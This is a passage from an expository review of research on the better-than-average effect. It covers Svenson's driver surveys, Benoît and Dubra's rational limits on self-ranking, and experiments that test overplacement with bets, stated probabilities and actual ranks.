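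Six points is not much in such a small group. Only 41 Americans rated their skill, and 19 of them chose the top fifth, about three more than the 40% limit allows. Jin and Okui tested whether a rational population could have exceeded the limits by chance. For each group of drivers, they tested all the limits together by drawing 5,000 new samples at random from that group's answers. The excess for American skill was far from significant, with p-values from 0.54 to 0.58 on three versions of the test. The excess for American safety was significant, with p-values from 0.015 to 0.03, and there was no evidence of overconfidence in either Swedish group. So only one of Svenson's four groups gives statistical evidence of true overconfidence, and that evidence depends on reading the answers as medians.

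However, the limits are loose, so being within them is weak evidence of rationality. If 51.4% of the Swedes gave themselves at least a 50% chance of being in the safest 30%, the others can have given themselves at most about a 9% chance on average, because the average across a rational population must be 30%. Those others include the 14% who placed themselves in the band just below. A rational population could hold such beliefs, but only if its evidence were unusual enough that people who think they are fairly safe had almost ruled out being a little safer.

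Benoît and Dubra themselves considered a stricter standard, under which better drivers must tend to receive better signals. This rules out some rankings within the limits, such as nearly everyone dividing evenly between the top quarter and the quarter below it. But they also found a case that meets the stricter standard even though three-quarters of people rank themselves in the top half. They concluded that it was not obvious how to use the standard to argue against the Swedish data.

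### Easy and hard tasks when everyone knows the difficulty

Moore and Healy's model works only when people are unsure how hard a task is. Benoît and Dubra's argument does not need this uncertainty.

They illustrate the difference with an invented trait, "g-ability", which is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across people who don't know their own level. Everyone takes a test and knows that a person with ability t passes with probability 0.7 + 0.2t, so 80% of people pass. Those who pass learn little, because they expected to pass, but they should still raise their median estimate of their ability from 0.50 to 0.53. As a result, 80% of people rank themselves above the median. If the chance of passing is 0.1 + 0.2t instead, 80% fail and lower their median estimate to 0.47. Most people therefore rank themselves above the median after the easy test and below it after the hard one, even though everyone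 knows exactly how hard each test is.

In Moore and Healy's model, the errors in people's impressions are symmetrical, so once people know how difficult a task is, good and bad news about their skill are equally common. In the g-ability example, success on an easy task is common and slightly encouraging, while failure is rare and much more discouraging. Driving without an accident seems to be the same kind of evidence as success in that example, even after drivers learn that most people can drive. The g-ability argument therefore fits experienced drivers better than Moore and Healy's does.

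Benoît and Dubra add that Kruger's students knew they were rating themselves at juggling or riding a bicycle. This objection to Moore and Healy is weaker than it seems, because people can know what a task is and still misjudge how well others do it. The g-ability example also produces only small shifts. Kruger's students placed themselves much further from the middle for driving and juggling, so they would have needed much stronger evidence about themselves than the single test in that example provides. Both mechanisms may operate at once, and the trivia experiment supports Moore and Healy's.

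### What the argument assumes

The limits on rational rankings hold only if people know how skill or performance varies in the group. Benoît and colleagues acknowledge that even rational people can exceed the limits on a quiz that is easier than they expected. The researcher is then mistaken to judge them on that one quiz, because their beliefs are right on average across easy and hard quizzes.

*Rational Confidence with Unknown Unknowns* (Swift, 2023) extends this to people who don't know how much there is to learn. Suppose people search for papers on a topic where zero, one, two or three are equally likely to exist. They find each further paper, if there is one, with probability 2/3, and have time to read only two. Someone who finds only one paper should think there is a 60% chance that it is the only one, in which case they have read more than the average person. If two papers exist, 67%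 of people will believe they have read more than average, but only 44% have. In other versions of the model, everybody believes they have read more than average.

Swift concludes that surveys like Svenson's are not evidence of irrationality, and suggests that there may be more to driving well than people realise. This could explain why most people rank themselves above the median at a particular skill. It is less convincing as an explanation of a general tendency to do so, because people in the model overrate themselves on topics that are larger than they expected and underrate themselves on topics that are smaller. These errors would balance if people shared an accurate prior about topics.

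Benoît and Dubra also assume that people answer honestly. Svenson's participants had nothing to gain from accuracy, and some may have wanted to seem competent or modest. If they changed their answers for either reason, the survey is weak evidence of what they believed.

The rational account of driving implies that drivers who cause accidents should rate themselves much lower, but there is some direct evidence against this. In 1965 Preston and Harris reported that drivers in hospital after an accident rated themselves about as highly as drivers with no accident. Benoît and Dubra discount this finding because many of the patients faced serious legal and financial consequences. The police blamed 34 of them for their accidents, but only 15 admitted responsibility. This is a fair reason to distrust the patients' answers, though it leaves open whether drivers with less to fear would have rated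 themselves lower.

Benoît and Dubra also suggest that older drivers should show less apparent overconfidence than younger ones, since they have had more time to learn how good they are. Moore and Healy observe that beginners tend to rank themselves below average and experienced drivers above it, which seems to contradict this. But beginners find driving hard, and Benoît and Dubra would also expect low rankings on a hard task. A fair test would therefore compare drivers who all find driving easy but differ in experience.

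Benoît and Dubra say they are not arguing that people are free of overconfidence. They show that a rational population could have produced most of the data, not that one did. They also concede that their reasoning makes a better-than-average effect no more likely than a worse-than-average one. If people rank themselves above average more often or more strongly than below it across many skills, the imbalance needs another explanation. Korbmacher and colleagues did find stronger effects for easy abilities than for hard ones.

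Some economists have proposed rational explanations for the better-than-average effect. *Rationally Misplaced Confidence* (Lemoine, 2018) describes a group of models in which people stop gathering information about themselves once the news is good enough. Those with discouraging results keep looking, and some later change their minds, so the number of confident people grows. This could explain why high rankings are more common than low ones, but the limits still apply because the people in these models update by Bayes' rule. Even if most of them ranked themselves above the median, the probabilities they all assigned to being there would still have to average 50%.

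## Tests using bets, stated probabilities and actual ranks

Surveys like Svenson's do not measure how sure people are of their rank, so in later experiments researchers asked participants for probabilities or offered them bets. Most of these experiments used tasks on which the researchers could check everyone's rank.

Merkle and Weber (2011), in *True Overconfidence*, asked participants for the probability that they belonged in each part of the ranking, such as each tenth. In a rational population, these probabilities must average 10% for every tenth. Most participants thought it highly probable that they ranked near the top and very unlikely that they were below average. One experiment asked about skills and virtues, and the other used tasks with known results. In both, participants' beliefs differed significantly from what a rational population would hold. On the tasks, people often finished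 lower than they expected, and the least skilled were especially overconfident.

Merkle's doctoral thesis, *Investor Beliefs and Actions* (2011), which includes this study, gives a more general reason to doubt the rational account. The account requires people to process information well and also to have received the right kind of evidence about themselves. The second requirement is the stronger objection, because drivers can feel encouraged by an accident-free year without doing any arithmetic.

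### Truck drivers predicting their own ranks

Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2010), in *Overconfidence is a Social Signaling Bias*, studied 1,063 trainees at a truck-driving school in the American Midwest. The trainees took a numeracy test and, in most cases, a standard IQ test, in groups of 20 to 30 people who had known each other for more than a week. Before and after each test, they predicted which fifth of their group their score would fall in, and they earned $2 for each correct prediction.

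Well over 60% of the trainees predicted a place in the top 40%, which could happen even if they were all rational. But Burks and colleagues derived a stricter condition. A trainee who wants the $2 should choose the fifth she thinks she is most likely to be in. If everybody does this rationally, the people who choose the middle fifth should come from that fifth more often than from any other.

The numeracy results broke this rule. Of the trainees who scored in the middle fifth, 18% had predicted the middle fifth, compared with 27% of those who scored one fifth lower and 40% of those in the bottom fifth. Since the fifths are about equal in size, a trainee who predicted the middle fifth was more than twice as likely to finish in the bottom fifth as in the middle one.

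To test whether chance could explain such results, the researchers found the rational pattern closest to the data and simulated 100,000 samples from it. Very few samples fitted it as badly as the real answers did (p = 0.005 for the IQ test and 0.001 for numeracy). This rules out the combination of a shared prior, Bayes' rule and honest answers, but it does not show which of the three failed.

Burks and colleagues also offered trainees the chance to learn their exact score and rank. In models like those Lemoine describes, people who had already had good news would decline the offer. Instead, for each fifth higher trainees placed themselves, they were about 3 percentage points more likely to ask for their IQ result and almost 6 points more likely to ask for their numeracy result. People who rate themselves highly do not seem to avoid feedback, at least when it is free.

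Results from a personality questionnaire suggested a different explanation. Among trainees who scored above the median for social dominance, 55% placed themselves in the top fifth for IQ, compared with 33% of the others, although 20% of each group actually scored that high. Trainees who were more sensitive to stress rated themselves lower, while those who valued close relationships rated themselves about the same as everyone else.

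Burks and colleagues concluded that people claim a high rank partly to influence what others think of them, which economists call social signalling. They could not tell whether the dominant trainees were exaggerating or believed what they said. Exaggerating would have cost a trainee at most $2.

### Bets on a quiz

Benoît, Dubra and Moore used larger prizes. In their betting experiment, 129 people saw some sample questions and then, before taking a 20-question quiz of maths and logic puzzles, chose between two ways of winning $10. They could bet on finishing in the top half on the quiz or draw a poker chip from a bag in which half the chips won.

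Of these people, 74% bet on themselves, so most thought they had at least a 50% chance of finishing in the top half. But some were not very sure of it, since 22% of those who had bet on themselves switched to the bag when it offered a 60% chance instead.

Participants also chose between a draw with a 50% chance of winning and a bet on finishing in the top 30%. Up to 60% of a rational population could prefer the bet, and 51.9% did, so the bets alone gave no evidence of true overconfidence. The quiz results did, because only 32.8% of the people who bet on finishing in the top 30% finished there, when at least half should have.

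The data can pass one test and fail the other because the limit on bets doesn't depend on who wins them. The 51.9% who bet on finishing in the top 30% were 67 people. If each had at least a 50% chance, about 34 of them should have finished there. The top 30% had room for 39 people, so the bets could have been reasonable if most of those places went to people who had bet on getting one. Only about 22 of the 67 finished in the top 30%, and about 20 of 67 people picked at random would have done so.

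In a second experiment, 74 students stated their chance of finishing in the top half. To encourage honest answers, the researchers had a computer pick a random number. If the student's stated chance was higher, she won $10 for finishing in the top half. Otherwise she entered a random draw in which the computer's number was her chance of winning. Suppose a student thinks her chance is 60% but says 80%. If the computer picks 70, she has to rely on what she thinks is a 60% chance of finishing in the top half, when an honest answer would have given her a 70% chance in the draw.

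The students' average answer was 67.2%. In a rational population it should have been 50%, or just under 52% allowing for the fact that they could choose only even numbers. As before, the number of confident students was within the rational limits, but too few of them succeeded:

| Belief | Share of people who held it | Rational limit | Share of them who succeeded | Share who should have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
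| At least a 50% chance of the top 30% (bets) | 51.9% | 60% | 32.8% | 50% |
| At least a 60% chance of the top half (bets) | 64.3% | 83.3% | 54.9% | 60% |
| At least an 80% chance of the top half (stated) | 35.1% | 62.5% | 58% | 80% |

The shortfall in the middle row could easily be due to chance, since even a rational population would produce it with a probability of 16.7%. For each of the other two rows, the probability was below 1%.

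Most of the excess confidence in the second experiment came from students with middling results on a five-question practice quiz. Those who got all five right gave themselves, on average, a 71% chance of finishing in the top half, and 71% of them did. Those who got three or four right were almost as confident, at 68% and 69%, but only 36% and 41% of them finished in the top half. They seem to have given too little weight to one or two mistakes on an easy quiz.

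Both experiments used easy quizzes. Benoît, Dubra and Moore told participants how earlier groups had scored, to keep them from underestimating how well others would do. In the betting experiment, they gave this information to only half the participants, and it made no difference to the bets. This is some evidence against the idea that people bet on themselves only because they misjudged the quiz.

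A poor quiz can also make accurate people look overconfident. If scores depended mostly on luck, people who were right about their ability would still win fewer bets than they expected. This is a concern for the top 30%, because the quiz was so easy that 21 people got every question right and 33 missed only one, so a single mistake could drop someone out of that group. Participants who knew how close the scores would be should have been less willing to bet on finishing in the top 30%, but some may not have known.

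The researchers also tried to make some participants want to do well by telling them that the quiz was an intelligence test and that intelligent people tend to earn more and live longer. These participants were no more likely than the others to bet on themselves, though they scored lower on the quiz. If a wish to feel clever causes overplacement, we might expect them to have bet on themselves more often, but a paragraph of instructions may not change how much people care about being intelligent.

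### The preference for control

Bets measure beliefs accurately only if people care about nothing but the money. Psychologists have found that people often prefer a bet on their own performance to a random draw with the same chance of winning, a tendency called a preference for control. Someone who thinks she has a 60% chance of finishing in the top half might therefore turn down a draw with a 70% chance of winning.

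Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of bets with unknown odds, should have the opposite effect, because people know the odds in a random draw but not their exact chance of finishing in the top half. In experiments by Heath and Tversky, however, people preferred betting on their own answers over a random draw when they felt competent in the subject. Their liking for those bets was apparently stronger than any dislike of the unknown odds.

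Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2022), in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, measured how much this preference distorts stated beliefs. They recruited 610 people through university laboratories in Amsterdam and Munich. Participants first did a memory task, trying to reproduce ten strings of numbers they had seen briefly. They then saw three sample questions from a logic quiz, learned the median score of earlier participants, and stated their chance of finishing in the top half.

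Half the participants had the usual choice between a bet on their quiz rank and a random draw. For the others, the draw could pay out only if they had correctly reproduced a randomly chosen string in the memory task. The researchers adjusted the odds so that the overall chance of winning was the same as in the ordinary draw. For example, someone who had reproduced 60% of the strings received a ticket with a 50% chance of paying out, which gave them the same 30% chance as the equivalent ticket in the other group. Both options therefore depended on the participant's own performance, so a preference for control gave them no reason to exaggerate.

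People with the usual choice gave themselves a 64.2% chance on average, compared with 54.5% for people whose bets all depended on themselves. The difference of 9.7 percentage points is about 18% of 54.5, hence the paper's estimate that the preference for control raises stated beliefs by 18%. The usual method's average was 14.2 points above 50%, and the 9.7-point difference is 68% of that excess, so at least 68% of the apparent overconfidence did not come from people's beliefs.

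The analysis left out 74 people who reproduced fewer than 30% of the strings, because no ticket could make the two bets equal for them. The estimate from the remaining 536 people is fairly imprecise. The reported t-statistic of 4.8 implies that the true difference could plausibly be about 6 to 14 points.

An earlier version of the paper, *Belief elicitation when more than money matters*, gave much lower figures of 7% and at least 27%. Those figures appear to come from a 2018 run with 313 people, which the researchers later discarded because a programming error had given participants missing or wrong information about their performance. The newer figures are more trustworthy, but none of the studies discussed here independently confirms them.

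The average of 54.5% was still significantly above 50%. Some of the remaining excess may be genuine overplacement, and some may come from wanting to look good, which could lead both groups to exaggerate. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli cite an experiment by Ewers and Zimmermann in which people rated their quiz performance more highly when they had to announce the rating in front of others as well as type it into a computer. This supports the social explanation that Burks and colleagues proposed.

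The 2020 working paper also describes an experiment in which 196 students bet on a quiz they had already taken. Some could win by finishing in the top half and others by finishing in the bottom half. Those betting on a top-half finish put their chance of one at 66.2% on average, and the answers of those betting on a bottom-half finish implied almost the same chance, 67.9%. The second figure should have been lower if people simply liked bets on their own performance, because those betting on a poor result would have overstated their chance of doing badly.

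The researchers interpret this as a liking for bets on success and an equally strong dislike of bets on failure. They admit that this result alone would also fit a simpler explanation, that people have no preference for control and state their true beliefs however they are paid. Their interpretation therefore depends on the experiment with the memory task. The new method in that experiment was more complicated than the usual one, so some participants may have been confused and given answers close to 50%, even though they had to answer five questions about the rules correctly before continuing.

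If the 18% estimate also applies to Benoît, Dubra and Moore's participants, it weakens their evidence considerably. The average stated chance of 67.2% would correspond to a true belief of about 57%, which is still too high. In the betting experiment, people would have preferred a bet on finishing in the top 30% to a 50% draw even if they thought they had only about a 42% chance of finishing there. About 28 of the 67 bettors, instead of 34, should then have finished in the top 30%. If each bettor's result were independent, a result as low as 22 would happen about 7% of the time, so it would no longer be clear evidence of overplacement.

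The other tests may have a similar problem. Merkle and Weber rewarded accuracy with a quadratic scoring rule, which pays more when someone gives a high probability to what happens. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli note that a preference for control can also distort answers under this rule. A truck driver who correctly predicted a place in the bottom fifth was paid for doing badly, which people seem to dislike. It is less clear that this dislike could explain why so many of the lowest scorers chose the middle.

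### Experiments that found little or no overplacement

Benoît, Dubra and Moore name two earlier experiments that could have detected true overconfidence but found no overplacement. Clark and Friesen (2008) paid people for accurate beliefs and adjusted the payments so that a dislike of risk would not affect their answers. In Moore and Healy's trivia experiment, underplacement on hard quizzes more than offset overplacement on easy ones. Benoît, Dubra and Moore used only easy quizzes, so their results do not show that people overplace themselves in general.

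In *True Overconfidence, Revealed through Actions*, Cheung and Johnstone (2017) inferred people's beliefs about their relative performance from how they invested. At the University of Sydney, 120 people did a five-minute trial of adding two-digit numbers, then decided how much of their earnings from a later round to put into a risky asset. In nine decisions, the return depended only on chance, at known odds, which showed how willing each person was to take risks. In nine others, it also depended on whether the person would finish in the top half of a group of four. If someone invested more in these than their willingness to take risks would predict, they were presumably confident of finishing in the top half.

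The investments implied that the 120 people, on average, put their chance of finishing in the top half at 53% or 54%, depending on the statistical model. Both figures are within ordinary sampling error of 50%. When asked directly, the same people gave an average of 56%. A preference for control should have made them invest more when their own performance mattered, so it cannot explain why the average was so close to 50%.

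Cheung and Johnstone gave a third of the participants only their score from the trial. They told another third how they had ranked among the roughly 20 people in the session, and told the rest both that rank and their rank within their group of four. Only the participants who knew just their score were overconfident as a group.

This fits Moore and Healy's explanation, because people can't tell from their own score alone how well others did. A few people in the better-informed groups were still much too confident or not confident enough, but their errors roughly cancelled out. But each group had only 40 people, and their beliefs varied widely, so the experiment could have missed an average overplacement of several percentage points.
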